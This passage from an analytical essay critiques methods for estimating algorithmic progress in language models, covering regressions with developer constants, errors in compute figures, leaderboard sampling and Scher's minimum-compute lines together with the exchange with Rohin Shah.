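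A missing term in the equation better explains at least part of the gap. The experimental exponent describes how fast the loss approaches a floor, the irreducible loss E. The preferred regression has no floor, so its exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls towards zero, and is naturally smaller. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, the floor is 1.5, and half of the remaining 1.5 is due to limited data. With an exponent of 0.37, ten times the data lowers the loss by 0.43. In an equation without a floor, half of the full 3.0 is due to limited data, and an exponent of 0.04 lowers the loss by 0.13. The effects of data differ about threefold in this example, although the exponents differ ninefold.

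Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight. When they added a floor to the equation, the exponents stayed at 0.068 and 0.040, and the halving time was 8.8 months. But the fitted floor was zero for WikiText-103 and close to zero for the other two benchmarks, so the new equation was almost the same as the old one, and the check does little to rule out the explanation. They say they had trouble getting plausible values for the floor. Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9 in their experiments, although on different text.

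If the missing floor is the cause, the halving time may still be close to correct. Leaving out the floor shrinks the yearly term and the exponent by about the same proportion, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, changes little. The factor of nine comes from dividing a yearly term fitted without a floor by an exponent fitted with one, which gives a rate that matches neither equation.

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that growth rates might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's. Ho still defends progress of "several times per year", with a best guess of 10× and an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, the further training of a model after it has learned to predict text.

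One of Ho's reasons is that several approaches all suggest fast progress. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because they all rely on models that developers chose to train and release, and the same selection could affect all of them. Ho's comparison of two models is more persuasive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Ho uses the scores of other GPT models to convert this difference into compute and estimates progress of 2× to 5× per year. Because the two models used about the same compute, a tendency for small models to use better methods can't distort the comparison itself. But gpt-oss-20b may be well above average for its date, and the conversion still needs a compute slope.

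Whitfill's later work does not support a ninefold correction either. Three months after the note, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated progress from the length of software tasks that models can complete. They took the compute slope from two families of models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, and got about 3.5× per year. The 95% interval is about 2× to 37×, and even its lower end is well above the 1.1× that the ninefold correction implies. They caution that two families are a narrow basis for the slope. The models are also newer and the measure of performance is different, so the result does not show how large the bias was in the loss study.

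### Random assignment and instruments

A correction has to remove the link between compute and latent quality. König and colleagues call this condition exchangeability, which here means that the amount of compute a model receives must be unrelated to how well it would have performed with any given amount. Whitfill proposes two ways to meet the condition, and notes that the problem affects almost all attempts to infer algorithmic progress from observational data.

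One option is to assign compute or algorithms at random in an experiment. If an experimenter trains the same recipe with several amounts of compute, the quality of the recipe can't influence how much compute it gets, so the compute slope for that recipe is unconfounded. Running old and new recipes side by side measures the efficiency gain directly. The main obstacle is cost. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that testing how well innovations work at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. That would show how compute affects the invention of new methods, not how much it improves a model when the methods stay the same.

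The other remedy keeps the observational data and adds an instrument, a variable that changes how much compute a developer uses but is otherwise unrelated to how well its models perform. If a national computing centre gave out machine time by lottery, winning would be a good instrument. Winners would train larger models than losers, but their methods would be no better on average. Dividing the difference in performance between winners and losers by the difference in ln(compute) would give b, which the researcher could then use to calculate the rate of progress.

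Real candidates tend to fail one of the two requirements. Chip prices affect compute, but they change for most developers at the same time, and the regression relies on differences in compute between models of the same date. Funding differs between developers, but it also pays for better researchers and better data. A ban on chip exports limits compute for only some developers, but it also gives their engineers a strong reason to work on efficiency, so it could change latent quality as well.

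No published study appears to have used an instrument to estimate algorithmic progress in language models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) comes closest, but it estimates how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for research compute. It relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices. Because rising productivity could drive both, it uses the local wage for skilled labour as an instrument for the ratio. The data are 27 yearly observations from four companies, and using the instrument changes the estimated elasticity of substitution only from 2.58 to 2.77 in one specification and from −0.10 to 0.13 in the other.

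Using local wages as an instrument would not solve the problem for algorithmic progress, because wages affect which researchers a developer can afford and therefore the quality of its methods. Whitfill and Wu write that they are still thinking about better instruments even for their own question, and they plan to run randomised trials.

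## How the mix of developers changes the estimate

Without an experiment or an instrument, researchers can at least give each developer its own constant in the regression, so that lasting differences between companies don't distort the estimate. Mertens and colleagues did this for their 809 models. They also ran the regression on three subsets of these models, and the coefficients imply halving times from about three months to about two years.

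### One equation, four samples

The equation is

logit(score) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, adjusted so that guessing scores 0%. Its logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. Taking the logit turns the S-shaped curve of scores against compute into a nearly straight line. The compute slope b is 0.789 in the full sample, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to 69%.

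Instead of a continuous date, the equation has three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. A period effect is the rise in the logit since the first period for the same developer and the same compute. Multiplying compute by M adds b × log₁₀(M) to the logit, so a period effect is worth a compute factor of

M = 10^(period effect / b)

For the last period in the full sample, this is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the halving time is 6.7 months.

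| Sample | Models | Compute slope | Effect of last period | Compute factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× | 6.7 months |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× | 17 months |
| Major developers, smaller half of models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× | 25 months |
| Major developers, larger half of models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× | 3.4 months |

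Mertens and colleagues publish the coefficients and the 7.5× factor. The other factors and all the halving times are approximate calculations from those coefficients, because releases are not spread evenly within each period.

All four slopes are statistically significant, but the period effects of 0.307 and 0.257 are not, so the results for the major developers as a group and for the smaller half of their models are compatible with no progress. If the errors in slope and period effect are independent, the 95% interval for the compute factor is roughly 0.25× to 12× in the smaller half and 2× to 1,300× in the larger half. A factor of 5× lies inside all four intervals, so the estimates may differ partly by chance. Still, a researcher who had collected only one of these samples would have reported a very different rate depending on which one it was.

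Leaving out the smaller developers hardly changes the slope, but it more than halves the period effect. Much of the progress in the full sample therefore comes from smaller developers, either because they improved or because better ones joined. The larger half of the major developers' models has about the same period effect as the full sample but a much flatter slope. If its slope matched the full sample's, its period effect would imply 10× progress instead of 51×.

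### The cheapest models and the best ones

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute with which any model reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a level models first passed in January 2023. Among the major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With the small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Even if these falls took until the end of March 2025, the halving time is at most about five months for the major developers and about two months with the small developers included.

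Part of the 50-fold fall comes from a change of developer. The regression attributes a factor of 7.5 to shared progress and a factor of about 10 to the switch from Google to Nvidia. The product is more than 50 partly because the Nvidia model also scores slightly higher. A developer that had Nvidia's methods from the start would have seen a much smaller fall.

The results for the record-setting models are very different. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute, and summarise this as 80–90%. These shares depend on where the compute scale starts, so a breakdown of the change between the two models is more informative. The logit of the score rose by 2.5. More compute contributed +2.9, shared progress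 +0.7, the change of developer +0.3, and factors specific to the two models −1.3.

Everything other than compute therefore adds up to about −0.3. Taken literally, this means that the frontier gain over these two years was negative and that OpenAI used its compute less efficiently in 2025 than Meta did in 2023. Mertens and colleagues interpret the −1.3 as a sign that GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. More likely, the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is much too high.

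### Guessed compute for closed models

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 4 × 10²⁷. They took parameter and token counts for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson, and acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 62 times lower, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch also labels it low-precision.

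The size of the computing cluster provides a second check. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usually used for training. Even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a third of the figure in the regression. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

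With the slope held at 0.789, Epoch AI's various figures imply that compute accounts for roughly 60–90% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, rather than more than 100%. With the lowest figure, the large negative model effect disappears. Compute is still the main cause, but methods now contribute as well.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 guessed models and again found that compute was the dominant cause of frontier progress. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2% and a compute figure of 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2024). The figure of 10²⁵·⁸ matches 6 × parameters × tokens when all 671 billion parameters are counted. With the 37 billion used for each token, training compute is 3.3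 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times lower.

This changes the result of the check. The two scores imply a rise of 1.8 in the logit, of which Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 to compute. (Their table gives a total of 2.5, which must be an error, and its components add up to only 1.2.) With the lower compute figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5, or about a quarter of the rise. The same mistake may explain why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers. Correcting it for every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope, so these numbers indicate the size of the problem but are not corrected estimates.

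### How errors in compute flatten the slope

Suppose the compute figures are right on average, but some are too high and others too low. These errors still make the fitted line flatter. Among the models with the highest recorded compute, more figures are too high than too low, so as a group these models perform worse than expected for their recorded compute. Among the models with the lowest recorded compute, more figures are too low, so these models seem to perform unusually well. Random errors in the scores don't flatten the line and only make the estimates less precise.

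Let λ be the share of the variation in recorded ln(compute), among models of the same date, that reflects real differences between them. The fitted slope is then λ × b. Because the regression credits too little of the rise in performance to growing compute, it credits too much to the date. As before, r is the true yearly growth of ln(efficiency) and c the yearly growth of ln(compute). The estimate becomes

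estimated rate = (r + (1 − λ) × c) / λ

This is the formula for latent algorithm quality with d = λ − 1. Overestimating a model's compute has the same effect on the regression as the model having poor methods. Random errors in compute therefore always raise estimated progress, provided they are unrelated to date, true compute and quality.

The effect can be large. Epoch AI's estimates of models' compute from their benchmark scores differed from known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose all the compute figures in a sample have errors of this size, and recorded compute differs 100-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from the same date. If the errors are roughly normal in logarithms, λ is about 0.7. With compute growing about 4× per year, true progress of 2.7× per year would then appear as 7.6×. If recorded compute differed only 30-fold, the same progress would appear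 as more than 50×.

In the full sample of 809, the 16 guessed compute figures can't flatten the slope this much unless their errors are enormous. They matter more among the larger models of the major developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the smaller half, so most of the guesses are probably in the larger half, where they could make up as much as a quarter of the 61 models. The slope is also flattest there, and measured progress is fastest. Guessed compute may therefore partly explain the 51× estimate. Running the regression on the larger half without the guesses would test this.

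Not all the errors are random, however. When Thompson (2026) guesses that a model has 2 trillion parameters, this means a range of about 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with a wider margin. To estimate the token count, Thompson multiplies the parameter count by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts the result using other evidence. Without that adjustment, a twofold error in the parameter count would become a fourfold error in compute, because it would enter the calculation twice.

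Some of these guesses agree well with other sources. Thompson put Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters each, and xAI's chief executive later confirmed the number. Both models share the same base, so this counts as one correct guess. For GPT-4o, Thompson's guesses of 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fairly close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

But Thompson also uses benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, as evidence of a model's size. This makes the regression partly circular, because it explains MMLU-Pro scores using compute figures inferred partly from those scores. An efficient model is assigned the compute of an average model with the same score, which hides its efficiency. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10²⁴. If a researcher inferred every compute figure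 in a sample from one fixed curve relating scores to compute, performance would depend only on compute and the regression would find no progress. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because later algorithmic progress would have made the figure too high.

Circular figures therefore lower the estimate of progress, whereas random errors raise it. Counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models lowers the estimate by making recent models look less efficient than they are, but it also raises the estimate by flattening the slope if those models are mostly large. Nobody can tell from the published results which effect is strongest.

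Leaving out closed models avoids the guesses but removes many of the models that set records. If the developers of closed models also have better methods than most others, the sample loses models that are both large and efficient. The remaining large models are then worse for their release date, which again flattens the slope and inflates the estimate of progress.

### A leaderboard as a sample

Most of the 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The leaderboard listed more than 4,000 models, so whether a model is in the regression depends mainly on whether Mertens and colleagues could find its training data size.

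The mix also depends on who wanted a model tested. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced a new version of the leaderboard, which included MMLU-Pro, in June 2024. Models from the first period therefore got their scores at least nine months after release, and only if somebody still thought them worth testing. Hugging Face gave priority to models that its staff and users had picked, and to those with the most votes. If this favoured the better old models, the scores overstate how good models were in the first period, and the regression underestimates progress.

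The leaderboard has no scores for closed models or for several of the largest open ones. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from the MMLU-Pro group's list, which includes scores that developers reported themselves. Hugging Face had started its leaderboard because developers often published scores obtained with prompts and settings that favoured their models. Inflated scores for the largest models would make the slope steeper and again make progress look slower.

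A larger problem is that many entries are versions of the same model. A developer trains a base model from scratch, and others can then fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose) or merge it with other models. Hugging Face describes entries that resulted from more than 20 such steps. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 211 base models account for 770 leaderboard entries. When they couldn't find a model's token count, they used its base model's, which is reasonable because fine-tuning usually adds few tokens.

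Each base model thus counts as many times as people uploaded versions of it, so popular ones have the most influence on the slope. Ho and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping at most three models per paper. The repeats also make the results look more precise than they are. If all versions of a base model were identical, the 770 entries would contain no more information than 211, and the true standard errors would be about 1.9 times as large as those calculated by treating the entries as independent. Mertens and colleagues allow for correlated errors among models from the same developer, but models that different developers fine-tune from the same base also share whatever was unusual about it.

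Repeats can also distort the dates. The leaderboard records when someone uploaded a model, so a version of Llama 2 uploaded in late 2024 counts as a model of the last period, even though Meta trained the base model in the first. Dating old methods as new makes progress look slower.

This might explain a pattern in the period effects. In the full sample, the effect of the middle period is 0.702, slightly more than the 0.692 of the last. These estimates imply a gain of almost 8× between the first and middle periods, followed by no progress. Open models are unlikely to have stopped improving in mid-2024, so a change in the kinds of models that people uploaded is a more plausible explanation. Keeping one entry per base model, dated by the base model's release, would remove both the repeats and the late dates.

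### What developer constants correct

If the regression gives each developer its own constant, or fixed effect, it estimates the compute slope by comparing models from the same developer. The constant absorbs a company's lasting advantage, so that advantage can't flatten the slope even if the company prefers to train small models.

This is an improvement, but only the ten major developers have their own constants. The other 687 models share three constants, one each for developers whose models are small, medium or large on average. The regression therefore doesn't adjust for lasting differences between developers in the same group. If the developers of small models in 2024 were better than those in 2023, the regression counts the change as progress.

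The constants also do not remove differences within each company, including the 41-fold gap in efficiency between the major developers' models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Whitfill's argument that developers choose compute after learning how good their methods are applies to projects within a company as well as to separate companies. If a company puts its most refined methods into its small models, the slope is too flat even with perfect constants.

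A constant also assumes that a company's advantage stays the same over time and at every scale. Mertens and colleagues say they have too few models to let the developer effects change between periods, but their split by model size shows how unstable the effects can be. The estimates make Nvidia's models about 46 times as efficient as Google's in the smaller half, but Google's about 170,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's in the larger half. No real difference in methods could be that large. One or two Nvidia models with bad scores or wrong compute figures might be enough to produce the second estimate, because the flat slope turns a moderate difference in scores into a huge difference in compute.

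Other checks in the paper are only partly reassuring. When Mertens and colleagues used quarterly periods or a smooth time trend instead, the developer effects and the division of the variance between compute, time and developer were similar. These results don't show whether the rate of progress stayed the same. Mertens and colleagues also let the compute slope differ between periods. The slope rises from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than 80%, so the test could easily miss a change large enough to matter.

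Company constants can increase the bias from errors in compute, because they remove the real differences in compute between companies but leave the errors that vary from model to model. Griliches and Hausman's *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* describes this problem in economic studies that follow the same firms or people over time. For example, suppose the real variance of ln(compute) is 4 and the errors add 0.5, so that λ is 0.89. With the same growth rates as before, the regression estimates true progress of 2.7× per year as 3.7×. If three quarters of the real variance is between companies, adding constants removes that part, which lowers λ to 0.67 and raises the estimate to 9×.

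Economists faced the same trade-off when estimating how much a firm's output depends on its labour and capital. Productive firms choose different amounts of both than less productive firms do, much as developers with good methods choose different amounts of compute. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, observe that researchers tried to avoid this bias by using "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made other problems worse. Adding a constant for every small developer, or for every developer in every period, would have the same drawback, because many small developers have few models and a developer with models in only one period adds no information about progress between periods.

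Whether to include developer constants also depends on the question. They help estimate how much a typical developer improved, because they stop the arrival of a better company from counting as progress. Regulators mostly need the catch-up gain, so they have to count that arrival. The catch-up gain includes the tenfold gain from Google's methods to Nvidia's, which a regression with developer constants leaves out.

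## Lines through the cheapest model at each performance level

Researchers who only want the catch-up gain can fix a performance level and track the least compute any model has used to reach it, instead of running a regression on all models. This doesn't require estimating a compute slope, so it avoids the biases in that slope. But the result depends on a few extreme models, some of which are extreme only because of luck or errors in the data.

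### From a threshold to a halving time

To measure progress at a score of 40 on some index, the researcher goes through the models that score at least 40 in order of release. The researcher keeps the first model, then each later one that used less compute than all the models before it. These models form the efficiency frontier at that level, and the researcher fits a line through their log₁₀(compute) and release dates. If the line falls by 1.2 a year, the compute needed to score 40 falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16×, each year, so it halves about every three months.

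In the invented sample of four models, the line at a score of 50 falls from 10²⁵ FLOP in year 0 to 10²⁴ FLOP in year 1. That gives the correct catch-up gain of 10×, whereas the regression gave 15×.

The method measures catch-up gains because every model after the first on each line reaches a performance level that an earlier model had already reached. A model that sets a new performance record changes the existing lines only if it also used less compute than earlier models, so the lines can't be used to measure the frontier gain.

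Ho and colleagues tried a simpler version in an appendix to their 2024 study. They chose three well-known models and fitted a line through models with a similar loss, not just the cheapest ones.

| Reference model | Range of losses | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3× |

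The appendix describes the savings as 5-fold to 100-fold "per year", but those rates would mean halving times of two to five months, so the figures must be totals over several years.

The first two ranges overlap, yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. Gopher's range is so wide that, with the paper's own scaling exponent of about 0.05, a model at the better end needs roughly 75 times the compute of a model at the worse end, even if both use the same methods. A later model in this range can therefore look efficient only because it performs worse. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these estimates, because the result depends on the choice of reference model and because they know the compute of few later models at each level.

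The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper also uses fixed capability levels in an appendix, but describes the method as quite unreliable. The estimates there range from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×.

### Scher's estimate of 16× to 60× per year

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, made this method central to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was the plain average of ten benchmarks. Scher kept distilled models in the sample because developers who are catching up can use distillation too.

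Scher drew lines at 13 levels, from 5 to 65 points. Only one model was on the line at 65, so that level has no rate. These are the other twelve:

| Index score | Models that reach it | Models on the line | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
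| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

The median is 16× per year. Scher also averaged the slopes using subjective weights, which are higher for levels from 15 to 45 and zero for those from 50 up. This average is 57× per year, which Scher rounds to 60×, equivalent to a halving time of two months.

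Much of the difference between 16× and 57× comes from the row for a score of 45, without which the weighted mean would be about 25×. The 30,000-fold annual fall in that row is extrapolated from a line that covers less than seven months and falls roughly 300-fold in that time. The 2.1× at a score of 50 is no more reliable, because it comes from two models released five weeks apart, the second with about 7% less compute.

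Scher's main results use only the compute figures that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". With only the confident figures, the median is 13× and the weighted mean is 47×. With all figures, including the speculative ones, the median rises to 70× while the weighted mean stays at 55×. The weighted mean is this steady only because it excludes the levels where the least certain figures distort the results most. At a performance level of 50, for example, including every figure makes xAI's Grok 4 the first model on the line, which then falls almost 700-fold in nine weeks, or by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ when extrapolated to a year.

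As a check, Scher compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher when it reasoned before answering. The untuned base versions of the two models had very close scores. An 11-fold saving in that time is equivalent to 47× per year. This is good evidence that savings of this size happen, and it doesn't depend on guesses about training compute. But Scher picked these models partly because both were near the efficiency frontier, so the comparison is weak evidence of the typical rate.

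Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher previously believed the rate was 3× per year.

### Why minima mislead

If a database understates one model's compute tenfold, a regression on 80 models barely changes. But a line through the models that used the least compute at each performance level may pass through the false figure, and later models can then join the line only by using less compute than that figure. Overstating a model's compute usually has no effect on the line, because a model with a high figure stays off it unless it was the first to reach its performance level.

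Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× per year because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher found the errors by investigating models that strongly affected the lines. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it mostly catches figures that are too low. A figure that is too high makes an efficient model look less efficient, so nobody has a reason to check it.

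Even with perfect data, the lowest compute observed at a given score falls as the number of models grows. Suppose methods don't improve at all, and the compute that different developers need for that score varies around a constant average with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (about a factor of 3). If the logarithm of compute is normally distributed, the lowest of 5 models is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 50 to be 2.25 below it. The difference of 1.09 standard deviations, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, means the expected minimum falls about 3.5-fold. If the sample grew from 5 to 50 models within a year, this would look like progress of 3.5× per year, a halving time of under seven months.

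A scatter of this size is realistic. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap between the major developers' models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Errors in the compute figures would add to the scatter.

Scher's line at 20 points shows how much this could matter. It starts with a single model in March 2023, and 51 models had reached that level by the end, 28 months later. With no progress and a scatter of half an order of magnitude, the expected minimum compute would still fall about 13-fold over that period, or 3× per year. The measured rate is 8.6× per year. Dividing 8.6 by 3 would overcorrect, because when methods improve quickly, old models stop being candidates for the minimum, so the number of candidates grows more slowly than the sample. Many of the 51 models also score far above 20 and used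 too much compute to be candidates.

The number of models on the lines is also weak evidence of progress. If n models come out in random order, the expected number of record lows is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 4.5 for 50 models. The expected total for Scher's nine levels from 5 to 45 is 38 records without any progress, compared with the actual 53. How far compute fell is stronger evidence, but it depends heavily on where each line starts.

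### When the first model is inefficient

The first model to reach a level may have used more compute than it needed, as AlexNet did, which makes later progress look faster.

Scher's own example is Grok 3, which starts the line at 45 points in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored above 45 and is estimated to have used far less compute. Scher notes that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

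Excess compute in the first model distorts the estimate more when the line spans less time. Suppose a line has only two models, and the first used ten times as much compute as necessary. If the models are two years apart, the excess multiplies the estimated annual factor by about 3. If they are seven months apart, it multiplies the factor by about 50. The lines for high performance levels in Scher's table span less time, which is one reason to distrust them more than the lines for low levels.

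The low levels have a related problem, because the first model on a line may score much higher than the line's level. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and starts the lines at 5, 10, 15 and 20, since the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3, but Epoch AI has no compute figure for it. The line at 5 therefore compares GPT-4's compute with that of later models that may score only a little over 5. Part of the fall in compute comes simply from training a worse model. The rate is lowest at 20, the level closest to GPT-4's score.

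Using only the confident compute figures removes the first four months of these lines, along with GPT-4. The rate at 5 points then drops from 16× to 3.2×, and the rate at 10 points from 70× to 1.15×.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that two models accounted for most of Scher's result: Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Shah thought both developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He expected Scher's method to give about the same rate as earlier work if these models were excluded. He also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because an average of the two would not accurately describe either.

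Scher had already done a leave-one-out check, which removes one model from a line, finds the cheapest models among the rest and refits the line. Llama 3.1-405B is on only the line at 25 points, where it is not the most influential model. With Grok 3 removed, the line at 45 still falls by 3.5 orders of magnitude per year. The lines at 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and still give 17× to 26×. Scher then reran the whole analysis without either model, and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×.

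Shah conceded that the claim had been wrong. Shah still thought that the drop in the mean was large for the loss of two data points, and preferred the median because it is less sensitive to outliers. Shah also noticed that a tiny model, LG's EXAONE 4.0 with 1.2 billion parameters, was important to the line at 25. (Its influence there has limits: whichever single model Scher removed, the rate at 25 stayed above 50×.)

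The rerun settles the narrow question about Grok 3 and Llama. It says less about the method's reliability, because the leave-one-out results vary a great deal at some levels:

| Index score | All models | Lowest with one model removed | Highest with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 9× | 22× |
| 10 | 70× | 1.15× | 10,000,000× |
| 20 | 8.6× | 8× | 33× |
| 35 | 26× | 21× | 9,500× |
| 40 | 17× | 8.5× | 17,000× |
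| 45 | 30,000× | 3,300× | 210,000× |

Scher focused on the lowest rates, which mostly remain high, and concluded that outliers are not the main cause of the fast progress. This is a fair reading of the lowest rates, but the highest rates at 35 and 40 depend heavily on one model. Both lines start on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Without R1, they would probably start with Grok 3 four weeks later. The estimates of 26× and 17× are therefore moderate only because R1, an efficient model, happened to reach these levels a month before Grok 3, an inefficient one.

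Leave-one-out checks can't detect the bias from using only the cheapest model at each performance level. When Scher removes that model, the next cheapest replaces it, and it is also unusually cheap for its performance.

Models missing from the data can also bias the estimated rate, and removing other models can't fix this. Scher pointed out that OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute, but there is no good estimate of its compute. If o1 had been in the data, the line would not have started at Grok 3, and the estimated rate would have been lower. Shah expected the absence of closed models to generally lower the estimated rate instead, because some of the missing models are efficient enough to have lowered the minimum. It is unclear which effect is larger.

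They also disagreed about what makes an estimate unreliable. Scher thought the *Rosetta Stone* paper was wrong to put its fixed-level estimates in an appendix for lack of data, when its main estimate took the compute slope from just 12 Llama models. Shah replied that the main issue was the wide range of the results, which seemed "very sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much", rather than the size of the dataset. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but noted that even the lower results were generally above 3×. Shah also thinks 3× is too low for catch-up progress, but still expects Scher's method to overestimate that progress, partly because developers increasingly optimise their models for benchmarks.

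### A forecast that nobody can score

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, according to Scher, scored 65.9 on the index. Scher used the estimate to predict that by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah's own forecast was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-thirteenth of the DeepSeek model's compute, with a narrower interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

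The date has passed, but the index they forecast no longer exists. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the company replaced version 3.0 in January 2026, dropping three of its ten tests and adding three harder ones. It revised the index six more times by the end of September. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the January change alone lowered the top score from 73 to 50. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 as the best model, with 63 points, so no model at any price had reached 65 on the version then in use.

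DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's own score also fell, although the model did not change. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which copies data from Artificial Analysis, listed a score of 32.9 in May 2026. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, which copies data from the same source, listed 25.4 in July.

The forecast's starting score also looks wrong. LLMBase lists the baseline model's results on all ten tests of the old index, and they average 57, while the forecast starts from 65.9. The higher score may belong to the similarly named DeepSeek V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025 according to Artificial Analysis. Scher's data are from 17 December, so a mix-up is possible. A mix-up would hardly affect the 16× median, but it would mean that the forecast started from too high a score.

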